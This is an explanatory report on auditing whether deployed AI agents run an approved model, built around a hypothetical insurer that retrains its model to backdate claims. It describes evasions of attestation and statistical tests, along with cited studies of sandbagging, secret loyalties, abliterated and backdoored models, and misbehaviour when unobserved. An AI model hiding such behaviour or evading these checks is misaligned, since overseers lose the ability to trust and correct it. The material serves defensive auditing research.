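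### What cloud companies offer

An operator can rent most of the necessary hardware, but the large AI services don't offer attestation. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed 20 ways of governing AI systems in use, relying mainly on documentation that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI had published by late May 2026. Google rents out protected virtual machines and Amazon rents out Nitro Enclaves, but their services for using ready-made models, Vertex AI and Bedrock, didn't give customers an attestation of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such option. No company provided a hardware-backed certificate for each answer.

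Ansari attributes the lack of attestations to product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that companies could offer them in two to three years. Certificates for each answer would take five to ten years, although KNOX shows that a working prototype is already possible.

Gloria Z describes consumer services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil that use attestation to show users that the company can't read their data. The user's app checks the attestation before it sends anything. An auditor could use much the same check to confirm which software is running.

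Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning so that their systems can recognize it when a customer sends it back. This could help when an operator uses the developer's service, because the operator can't forge the developer's signature. However, outsiders can't verify these signatures themselves, so a regulator would have to ask the developer, and the signature wouldn't help if the developer was under suspicion.

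### Mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash. After running the model, it converts the calculation into a very large set of equations and generates a short proof that the committed weights satisfy them. A false proof would almost certainly fail the verifier's check.

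*FlashProve-Next* (2026) argues for using mathematical proofs, which, unlike attestation, don't require trust in the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware and aren't limited to certain chips.

Speed has been the difficulty, but it has improved greatly. *Sable* (2026) compares how long several systems take per parameter and per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The third column below shows the time for a model of the insurer's size at those rates, assuming that time grows in proportion to model size.

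| System | Picoseconds per parameter per token | Time to prove 1,000 tokens, 70 billion parameters | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 30.2 | About 35 minutes | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 0.56 | About 39 seconds | Yes |
| *Sable* | 0.48–0.75 | 34–53 seconds | No |

Part of the improvement comes from faster chips, and FlashProve's rate counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Proving is still far slower than running the model. *FlashProve-Next* reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to read the prompt.

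That is too slow for every claim, but it might be practical for a sample. Suppose the insurer had to commit to each answer as it was produced, and the retrained model wrote 1% of them. An examiner who demanded proofs for 300 random answers would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that the insurer couldn't prove. At FlashProve's rate, 300 proofs of 1,000 tokens each would take a little over three hours. The insurer's model is open-weight, so it might not matter that *Sable* doesn't hide the weights, but the claimants' data would still need protection.

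FlashProve and similar systems also prove a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers or fixed decimals. The software that companies normally use rounds differently, so it may choose a different word when the text is long or two words are almost equally likely. An honest insurer could not then prove its own answer. *Sable* addresses this by specifying every rounding step exactly.

### The right weights can still do the wrong thing

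A valid attestation identifies a model but doesn't show whether that model refuses unlawful requests. In Rivasseau's experiment, the unaltered Llama 3.3 70B usually agreed to delete evidence. If that were the approved model, the insurer could pass every attestation and still have agents that falsify records.

One remedy is to attach test results to the weights' hash, as Schnabl and colleagues do. *Attestable Audit* proposes a certificate that does this, for example by giving a model's score on resisting malicious instructions. The results are relevant only if the tests cover the behavior in question. The Attestable Audits prototype tested general knowledge, summarizing and toxic chat, which wouldn't show whether a model backdates claims. A regulator could write its own backdating test and run it in a protected area, so that the insurer couldn't see the questions and train the model to pass.

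Even a relevant score may not apply once the model is in use, because the system prompt can change the model's behaviour. If the measurement covers only the program and the weights, the insurer can rewrite the prompt every day without affecting the attestation. Gloria Z considers incomplete measurement perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail. A Trail of Bits security audit of WhatsApp's design found that settings supplied at start-up could change the system's behaviour without changing the measurement. KNOX has a smaller gap of the same kind, because its hardware report doesn't directly confirm that the limits on the agent's access to the operating system are in force.

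Including the prompt in the signed record, as the Trusted Model Environment does, solves much of this. The regulator would need the hash of the approved prompt for comparison. The signed record would also cover a manager's message to the agent, but only as a hash. If the insurer deleted the message, the examiner would know that the agent had received some text but could not recover it.

### When the operator owns the machines

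Attestation is more convincing when the insurer rents its servers, because tampering with the chips would require access to the cloud company's building. An insurer with its own data centre already has physical access. In 2025 researchers published several attacks that use physical access to a server to extract secrets from trusted execution environments. The manufacturers say their designs are meant to stop software attacks, not physical ones, and Duddu and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from KNOX's guarantees. Gloria Z notes that anyone who obtains a chip's key can sign a valid-looking report about any software.

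*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that regulators should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as international nuclear inspections do, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. At the insurer, this might mean seals on the server cabinets and unannounced visits to check them. A broken seal would give the regulator a reason to stop accepting that machine's reports, though it wouldn't show what the insurer had run. The risk of discovery might be enough to deter an ordinary company. The regulator could also require high-risk agents to run on rented servers.

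These measures are weaker when the operator is a government, the case that most concerns O'Keefe. A government may have skilled attackers and may be able to pressure the chip manufacturer. Ansari rated none of the 20 mechanisms in *Beyond Training* as adequate against an operator with a state's resources. Attestation was one of three that offered partial protection.

### Machines without an attestation

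The insurer could also leave the attested machines unchanged and do the unlawful work elsewhere. Gloria Z points out that the insurer wouldn't need a second computer, because a hypervisor can start another virtual machine on the same hardware, running a different model. Each virtual machine is isolated, so the first can't detect the second. The examiner would receive a valid attestation from the first while the insurer used the second to backdate claims. If only 1% of claims needed a false date, the hidden model would need very little computing power.

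One response is to count all the operator's computers and account for what each does, which requires records from suppliers. Another is for other organizations to accept work only if it carries a valid attestation. The insurer could still run an unattested model, but those organizations would reject that model's output.

Developers can enforce a version of this rule for models whose weights are secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe giving a customer encrypted weights and releasing the decryption key only to an attested program that the developer has approved. An operator couldn't then fine-tune the weights or copy them to an unprotected machine. This wouldn't have stopped the insurer, whose model anyone can download.

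For an open-weight model, the people and organizations that deal with the insurer would have to do the checking. Suppose a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, agrees to pay its share of a claim only if the decision comes with a signed record. Its software would need the regulator's current list of approved manifests, the chip manufacturers' certificates, and a list of firmware versions with known security flaws. It would check that the hash in the record matches the decision it received, so the insurer couldn't correct even a typo without producing a new record.

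The reinsurer would also need proof of when each decision was made. It could send a nonce in a live exchange, but not for a decision that arrives by post or email. The insurer could have the approved model write a decision in September and date it March. To prevent this, the insurer would have to enter each record in a public transparency log when the agent produced it, and the reinsurer would have to look up the entry.

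Most importantly, the reinsurer has to reject work that fails the check, even when the cause is an expired certificate or a server fault. If it made regular exceptions, the insurer could use them to get unattested work through. The reinsurer also needs a rule for work by human staff, because the insurer could have its hidden model write a decision and then claim an employee wrote it. The reinsurer could require a named employee to sign any decision that lacks an attestation. That employee could refuse to sign, or could testify later, which would restore some of the check that human staff provide.

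The insurer might also give the approved agent a finished decision and ask it to copy the text. The signed record would still be valid, and only the original request would show that the agent had only copied the decision. The regulator would therefore have to require the insurer to keep its requests in full.

This approach works best for things that leave the company, such as letters, payments and regulatory filings. A backdated entry in the insurer's own claims database may never reach anyone who would check it. The regulator could require a separate company to hold the database and accept only changes that carry a valid attestation, but that company would have access to every claim unless a system were built to keep the claims encrypted.

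## Statistical tests of which model wrote the answers

Claimants and reinsurers can read what the insurer's agents write, even though they usually can't inspect its files or demand an attestation. An examiner can also send the agents requests. Models differ in vocabulary, phrasing and habits, so a large enough set of answers can show that the approved model probably didn't write them all.

Researchers have developed these tests mainly for customers who rent a model over the internet and suspect the seller of running a cheaper one. The insurer's retrained model is harder to detect than such a substitute because it is a close copy of the approved model, but the examiner has the advantage of being able to download the approved model and run it.

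### Comparing two sets of answers

The examiner first runs an unaltered copy of the approved model with the system prompt and settings the insurer has declared, then sends the same requests to this copy and to the insurer's system. Because models generate text partly at random, one answer is rarely enough to show whether the two systems run the same model, so the examiner compares many.

Asking for a random digit is a surprisingly good test of which model is answering. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that Google's Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations. If a system that supposedly ran this model answered 3 only 60 times in 100, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

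A permutation test checks whether the answers from two systems differ by more than chance would explain. The examiner pools 100 answers from each system, splits the 200 answers at random into two groups of 100, and measures how much the groups differ. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. If the examiner flags an operator only when the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, an honest operator has a 5% chance of being flagged, which is called the false-alarm rate.

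The test's power is the chance that it raises an alarm when the operator has substituted another model. A test whose power is no higher than its false-alarm rate is useless, because it flags honest operators at least as often as guilty ones. Even a good test can flag more honest operators than guilty ones when few have substituted a model. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 operators, ten of which have substituted a model, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. The test will catch about eight of the ten and also flag about 50 honest operators. An alarm therefore justifies an inspection but not a penalty.

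In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin extended this approach to longer answers with Model Equality Testing, which later researchers use as a baseline. The tester counts the positions at which two answers contain the same token, then compares the average agreement within each set of answers with the average between the two sets. If answers from the same system agreed at an average of 12 of 50 positions and answers from different systems at 9, the difference score would be 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. Two sets from the same model would score about zero. The tester then uses a permutation test to check whether a score of 6 could be due to chance.

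### Small differences and partial substitution

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods on a subtle substitution, in which the seller replaces a model with a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. The classifiers identified the right version between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time.

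Model Equality Testing did little better. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 even when the compressed copy wrote every answer. It worked better on models with 70 billion parameters, but not when the operator used the compressed copy for only some requests. When the copy wrote 20% of the answers, power fell to about 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate.

Simpler checks also failed. When asked what they were, models that answered truthfully usually gave only a family name and a developer, and a one-line system prompt could make many of them claim to be Meta's Llama. Standard exam questions barely distinguished Llama 3 70B, which scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, from its compressed copy, which scored 77.8%. An operator could also recognize well-known exam questions and send them to the genuine model.

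Cai and colleagues concluded that testers who see only text can't reliably detect subtle model substitution by a determined operator. They had more success with log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was under the model, but many services don't release them. An examiner with legal powers might be able to demand them from the insurer.

A compressed copy is hard to detect because it behaves almost exactly like the original, which also makes it harmless for most purposes. The insurer's change is more troubling because it could be nearly undetectable in most answers and still do serious harm in a few.

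### How many requests an audit needs

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for working out in advance how many requests will be enough. The tester asks for short random strings, such as digits or coin flips. A classifier trained on labelled examples scores how untypical each answer is of the approved model. An answer that scores above a set threshold is called a "tell".

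Let *e* be the share of answers that the substitute writes, and *q* the chance that one of those answers is a tell. Each answer then has a chance of *eq* of exposing the substitution. The chance that *m* answers contain no tell at all is (1 − *eq*)^*m*, which is at most exp(−*eqm*). If the tester accepts a chance *d* of missing the substitution, the number of requests needed is:

*m* = ln(1/*d*) / (*eq*)

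Suppose the substitute writes 10% of the answers, 42% of its answers are tells, and the tester accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitute. Then the tester needs *m* = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42), or about 72 requests. If the substitute writes only 1% of the answers, the tester needs about 714.

The formula holds only if the approved model almost never produces a tell. For the overall false-alarm rate to stay at 5% over 72 requests, no more than about one in 1,440 of that model's answers can be a tell. To be 95% confident of this, a tester would have to see roughly 4,300 of its answers without a tell. If the approved model produces tells more often, the tester has to detect a small rise in tells, and the number of requests needed grows with 1/*e*². Detecting a share one-tenth as large would then take 100 times as many requests.

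The formula also assumes that every request is equally likely to reach the substitute. This is reasonable for a seller who wants to save money, but the insurer could send only backdating requests to its retrained model. A tester asking about random digits would then never reach that model, so *e* would be zero and no number of requests would be enough to detect it.

Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. They mixed real answers from pairs of models to imitate partial substitution. With 80 requests, IRIS detected a 30% share of substituted answers 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. It also estimated the share to within about 4 percentage points when its library included the substitute. These results cover only 218 of the 272 pairs. The models in the other 54 were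 too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related, and a fine-tuned copy of the approved model would be even more closely related to it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared companies that offered the same open-weight model. IRIS could distinguish the two services in 14 of 15 pairs, which the researchers attribute to differences in compression and software. An examiner who gets an alarm would have to rule out the same explanations at the insurer.

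### Allowing for honest differences

Honest operators running the same model may change its temperature (which controls how random its word choices are), discourage it from repeating itself, or add a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these differences.

The tester runs each answer through a copy of the approved model and measures how surprising each token is. If the model gave a token the probability *p*, its surprise is −ln *p*. A token with a probability of 50% scores 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.1% scores 6.9. The tester adds up the scores and compares the total with what the approved model's own writing would produce:

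*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / typical spread

The tester then finds the temperature at which the *z* scores of all the answers add up to roughly zero. This cancels out much of the effect of an honest operator's settings, because those shift every answer. If another model wrote a tenth of the answers, they should still stand out. The tester counts the answers with a *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. Mei and colleagues ran the approved model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set the limit so that each configuration exceeded it at most 5% of the time. In one setting, the limit was seven answers out of 200.

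The API-TAIL evaluation used 143,955 answers from real services, including 26 honest endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests for a particular model). The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 at each honest endpoint. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, again imitated by mixing answers, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Model Equality Testing, adjusted to allow for the same honest differences, had zero power in the two settings where the evaluation compared it directly with API-TAIL. An API-TAIL audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip.

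The table shows how much statistical power depends on the choice of substitute for one approved model, Qwen3.8-27B, at 10% substitution and 200 requests.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens, with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling with a different design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
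| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside company | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |

All three settings where the test's power was below 0.69 involved the previous release of the same model. In the worst setting, power was only 0.07 even when the old release wrote a quarter of the answers and the tester made 400 requests. A lightly retrained copy could be harder to detect than the previous release.

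One service openly adds its own system prompt to every request, which led API-TAIL to flag it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with longer ones. The insurer's agents all have a system prompt, so the examiner would have to include it when scoring their answers. If the insurer provided the wrong prompt, the test might flag the answers for that reason alone, which would also be worth knowing.

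### Long conversations and recognizable questions

Agents often work through long exchanges that include letters, claim files and earlier replies. Tian found that this earlier text can skew a test in both directions. When one model takes over a conversation from another, it imitates the style of the earlier text. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was substituted for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a text classifier detected the substitution 97% of the time if DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% of the time if it had taken over halfway through.

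A model's answer patterns can also change when nobody has swapped the model. In long conversations, the random digit Gemma picked most often switched from 3 to 7. A tester whose baseline came from fresh conversations would have wrongly flagged the model as swapped every time.

Tian's solution, LINEUP, gives the approved model the same conversation up to that point and asks it for several answers. The tester then ranks the operator's answer among them by how typical it is of the approved model. With four answers for comparison, an honest operator's answer has a one in five chance of coming last, and a one in 625 chance of doing so at four separate points in a conversation. In trials with two approved models and six pairs of approved model and substitute, LINEUP had a false-alarm rate of 0.056 and detected 81% of the substitutions after checking four answers. This took 16 requests to the approved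 model, which cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet.

With LINEUP, the operator also sees only ordinary conversation, whereas most other test questions are easy to spot. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognized 98% of several common types of test question while mistaking only 1% of ordinary requests for tests. An operator with such a classifier could send the test questions to the approved model and everything else to the substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing the answers to each question separately before combining the results. A few questions that the operator fails to recognize can then still reveal the substitution, but the method doesn't help if the operator recognizes them all.

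### When the name stays the same and the system changes

An examiner can test against the approved version only if they still have access to it. Access is easy for the insurer's downloadable model, but an operator that rents a model may know it only by name.

For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, always using the same prompt, account and settings. Each response included a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration that produced it. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses. Names that included a release date, which customers often treat as fixed versions, also returned multiple codes.

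Many of these differences may reflect hardware or routing and have little effect on the answers, but OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, so an outsider can't tell which ones matter. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a safety finding loses much of its value if nobody can establish which system it was about. If an auditor approved a rented model in February and got different answers in September, the operator, the developer or the cloud company might have caused the change. The auditor could narrow down the cause by testing the developer's own service on the same day, although that service might also have changed since February.

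Regular monitoring can at least show when something changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities of the first token in each reply. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from a software update.

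### A lightly retrained copy

A seller who switches to a cheaper model changes the answers to nearly every request. The insurer's retrained agents, however, might write ordinary letters much as before and differ noticeably only when somebody asks for a false date. Even so, fine-tuning usually alters weights the model uses for all its answers, so it can slightly change unrelated ones too.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to look for these traces. They set the temperature to its minimum, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and searched for short prompts at which two tokens were almost exactly tied. Rounding errors make the model alternate between the two. A very small change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives the same token every time.

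They tested this on nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, using five such prompts and three new answers to each. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87, meaning that, given one changed and one unchanged model, it would give the changed one the higher score 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, it found eight lasting changes, one of which matched an entry in a company's public change log.

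This is encouraging for the examiner, because the prompts don't have to be about insurance. But the method might not work as well on an adapter. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues found that adapters were hard to detect with every method they tried. After 256 training steps, an adapter had changed the weights of one small model about 1/250 as much as ordinary fine-tuning had. They deliberately made detection hard by training very gently on everyday conversations. An adapter strong enough to remove refusals might be easier to detect, but they didn't test one, or any model as large as the insurer's.

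Such a sensitive test would also detect a difference if the insurer had changed its chips or software, or trained the model to write kinder letters. The examiner would need either a copy of the approved model on the same equipment or answers collected from the insurer before 10 March. If the insurer had switched models only for backdating requests, all the test prompts would go to the approved model. The examiner would then have to test directly whether the agents refuse backdating requests, or find records of those requests.

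### Replaying stored answers

The insurer's logs may contain those requests and the agents' answers. In a replay, an auditor gives a stored request to a trusted copy of the approved model and checks whether the copy could have produced the stored answer. A replay in September could show what the agents were running in April, if the insurer still had the April records.

An auditor can't rely on running a request again and looking for an identical answer, because the answers often differ even when the operator is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model, given the same input 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, which depends partly on how many other requests the chips are handling. *Causal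 Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model repeats its answers exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed, the number that determines its random choices. *EigenAI* (2026) describes exact repetition on fixed types of graphics chip with specially written software. The insurer's 2,000 agents probably wouldn't have run under either set of conditions, so the auditor needs a method that tolerates rounding errors.

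Karvonen and colleagues developed a statistical test for operators that record the seed used to generate random numbers. To choose a token, the model gives every candidate a score, adds a random number to each score, and picks the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate the random numbers, then run the stored request and answer through the approved model together to check every token. This is faster than generating the answer again.

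Suppose an agent had to enter the month a claim arrived, and the approved model's totals were 9.1 for "March", 6.5 for "April" and 2.4 for "February". The gap is the highest total minus the total for the stored answer. If the stored answer is "March", the gap is zero. A gap of 0.1 might be a rounding error. If the stored answer is "February", the gap is 6.7, which is very hard to explain unless the model, the request or the settings were different.

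In experiments with three models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the operator had followed the declared configuration. Most tokens also match after a minor change, so the auditor usually has to average the gaps over many tokens. With 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took a few thousand tokens, and for one model the smallest changes were hard to detect when the auditor used a different type of chip. They didn't test fine-tuning.

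An auditor without the seed can measure how likely the approved model was to write the stored text. Detecting some changes this way takes roughly five to ten times as much text as it does with the seed, and an operator can defeat the test by adjusting the temperature. The seed is a single number, so operators could easily store it if a regulator required them to. Operators can also store short summaries of the model's internal calculations, which have been enough to detect 4-bit compression from only two tokens. But anyone with the approved model can calculate these summaries for any text, so they don't prove that the model wrote it.

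Replay could also show when the change happened. If the agents had been working since 1 January, the auditor could check 5,000 tokens from each day up to 20 September, about 1.3 million in all. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, so this would be affordable even with long claim files to read. A false-alarm rate of 5% would flag about three of the 68 days before the change. If replay could detect the retraining in ordinary letters, it would flag nearly every day from 10 March until the insurer restored the original file.

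Replay is likely to work best on the backdating requests, where the two models differ most. The approved model would probably start its answer with a refusal, while the stored answer might begin with "Done". If the approved model sometimes complies, the auditor would need the seed or more examples. Llama 3.3 70B deleted evidence for Rivasseau seven times out of ten. If an approved model backdated files that often, one compliant answer would prove little, but the chance of 20 in a row would be less than 0.1%.

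The auditor needs everything the agent received, including the system prompt, any documents it looked up and the results of its tool calls. If the insurer had removed a manager's instruction from the record, the stored answer might no longer fit the request. If the insurer had changed only the system prompt and kept an accurate record, the replay would succeed, and the auditor would find the change by reading the prompt.

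The auditor also needs the weights, so if the model is secret, only the developer and anyone it trusts with a copy can do the replay. *FlashProve-Next* aims to remove this requirement with a mathematical proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer. The proof would cover any hidden prompts as well as the weights.

Some systems offer a "replay" that doesn't test the model. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes between rerunning a live model and reconstructing an agent's actions from a sealed record. Software that plays back stored answers will reproduce them perfectly whichever model wrote them. Such a replay can show what an agent did to a claim file, but not whether the insurer had retrained the model.

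The insurer could also forge the records. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a successful replay shows that the answers agree with a reference model, not that the original run took place. In September the insurer could replace the stored answers with new ones from the approved model, and the new answers would pass. To detect this, the auditor would need copies of the original answers outside the insurer's control, such as the letters that claimants received.

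## Audits that look for missing refusals

An examiner who wants to know whether the insurer's agents still refuse to backdate claims can ask them to backdate one. If an agent complies, the examiner has found a missing refusal but doesn't yet know why it is missing. An agent that refuses might still comply in circumstances the examiner didn't think to test.

To measure auditors' accuracy, researchers alter some models and ask the auditors to identify them. Because the researchers know which models they altered, they can count how many of those the auditors miss and how many unaltered models the auditors wrongly flag.

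### Why the innocent models matter

In a typical experiment, auditors judge a mix of altered models and controls, which are models that the researchers left alone or changed harmlessly. Without controls, an auditor who flagged every model would get a perfect score. The auditors get a fixed amount of time or computing power and a fixed level of access. Some can only chat with a model, while others also get its training data, its weights or the original version for comparison.

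*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team produced five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on some tests, as a model might to hide dangerous abilities. The other three were controls that performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours questioning the models, reading transcripts and analysing activations. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three controls. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five verdicts right, the same number it would have got by accusing all five.

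The insurer's examiner would face a similar difficulty, although sandbagging is different from losing refusals. An agent trained on years of the insurer's letters would probably have odd habits too.

A control is most useful if it closely resembles the altered model. *SilentCall* (2026) points out that fine-tuning always changes the weights, so a change proves nothing until the auditor compares it with the change from harmless training of the same kind. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a poor match produced false alarms. The test flagged two of six clean models, both of which had learned in much smaller steps than the models used to set the alarm threshold. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses an especially close match. Its two models learn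 from the same requests in the same order and differ only in whether the sample answers to harmful requests comply or refuse.

### An AI agent as the auditor

Checking every fine-tuning job that customers run on a developer's servers by hand would take a lot of staff time, so Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave the work to an AI agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They prepared eight models with harmful alterations and five benign ones. Each training example for the altered models looked harmless on its own, so ordinary content filters would not have stopped it.

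The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training examples, question the model as it was before and after training, send it a standard set of 330 harmful requests, and write code. It then gave the model a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often the agent caught the altered models at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

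| What the agent could do | Altered models caught |
|---|---|
| Question both versions of the model | 1.4% |
| Send the standard harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data, question both versions, and adapt the harmful requests to what it had read | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to write code | 56.2% |

Adapting the requests made such a difference because several of the altered models refused the agent's plain harmful requests and complied only when a request took a particular form. The agent could often work out that form from the training data.

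The 1% false-alarm rate comes from one alarm in 100 audits of only five benign models, which is too few to predict how often the agent would wrongly flag real customers. When Egler and colleagues raised the threshold until no benign model set off an alarm, the agent with all its tools caught only 6.2% of the altered models. A second agent that reviewed ten separate audits of each model caught 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

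Some of the high scores for benign models reflected real failures. One model, trained on text in Kashmiri, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. Egler and colleagues also note that a skilled auditor can prompt even a benign model to misbehave. The insurer's examiner should therefore test the approved model as hard as the deployed one.

A newer benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gives auditors a harder task because they don't know what kind of behaviour to look for. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and then trained further to make it less likely to admit this. An auditing agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts by chatting alone,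 and in 58.0% with its best tool, in which a second model wrote a wide variety of texts for the audited model to continue.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. AuditBench included no unaltered models, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would falsely accuse an operator.

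### What the auditor already suspects

Unlike that agent, the insurer's examiner knows which act to look for and who would benefit from it. An experiment on secret loyalties suggests that this kind of knowledge helps, but perhaps not by much.

A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves a particular person or organization. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would favour one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. In test conversations that met this condition, all three models did so about 70% of the time. They almost never did so for a different politician or when the condition was absent. The training data included many conversations that nearly met the condition and in which the model refused, which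 made the behaviour more selective.

All the auditors could do was talk to the models, but they had five levels of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can also have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor knows the condition that sets off the behaviour, but not whom the model serves.
4. The auditor knows whom the model serves, but not the condition.
5. The auditor knows both.

Lamerton and Roger tried five questioning techniques and collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level. At the first three levels, none of the techniques exposed any of the models. At the fourth, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model.

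At the fifth level, an automated auditing program called Petri brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had altered it. An auditor who hadn't tested the unaltered version could have mistaken those answers for evidence of tampering.

The examiner at the insurer is probably between the fourth and fifth levels. If the agents backdate any file on request, the examiner will find out by asking a few direct questions. If they do so only for certain managers or kinds of claim, the examiner may have to guess which ones.

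The training data gave much better leads than the conversations. Lamerton and Roger had another model read 100 random training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from that part. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations did, and at 3.125%, one of three did. Every sample gave at least one genuine lead, but these numbers are very small. The rating model also gave many harmful conversations a lower rating. At 12.5%, a sample of 100 would contain 12 or 13 harmful conversations on average, and only five got the top rating.

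### Looking for refusals inside the model

Some people remove a model's refusals without further training by finding a pattern in its activations that accompanies refusing, then editing the weights to suppress it. Users of open-weight models call this abliteration. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a survey that found 8,608 collections of models with weakened safeguards on one website. The modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

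*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tests for missing refusals by comparing a suspect model with a trusted original. It checks whether the suspect's activations differ as much between harmful and harmless requests as the original's do, and whether the change in the weights is concentrated in one strong pattern, a measure that builds on the work of Zhong and Raghunathan. The combined test caught 53 of 57 publicly available models without refusals and flagged 14% of 37 harmless modifications. When Hurtado set the threshold without using any models from the family under test, the test caught 90% of the models without refusals and flagged 11% of the harmless modifications.

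An operator who chooses the "original" can defeat the test by supplying a second altered model that looks like the first. As with reference hashes, the copy has to come from the developer or regulator. Hurtado also trained one small model to pass the test, and it passed while still giving unsafe answers to all 20 harmful requests. None of the six models that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning escaped the weight measure this way, so such a failure probably requires an operator who knows about the test and prepares for it.

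Messenger's scanner can work without the original model for comparison, but it classified only 10 of 14 models correctly. One model fine-tuned to remove its refusals looked intact internally, yet complied with 97% of harmful requests. Another model, an unmodified release of Mistral 7B, complied with 95%. An internal scan therefore can't replace testing how a model responds to harmful requests.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. The researchers trained five models, each with a fault that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten questioning techniques failed to distinguish these models from matched controls.

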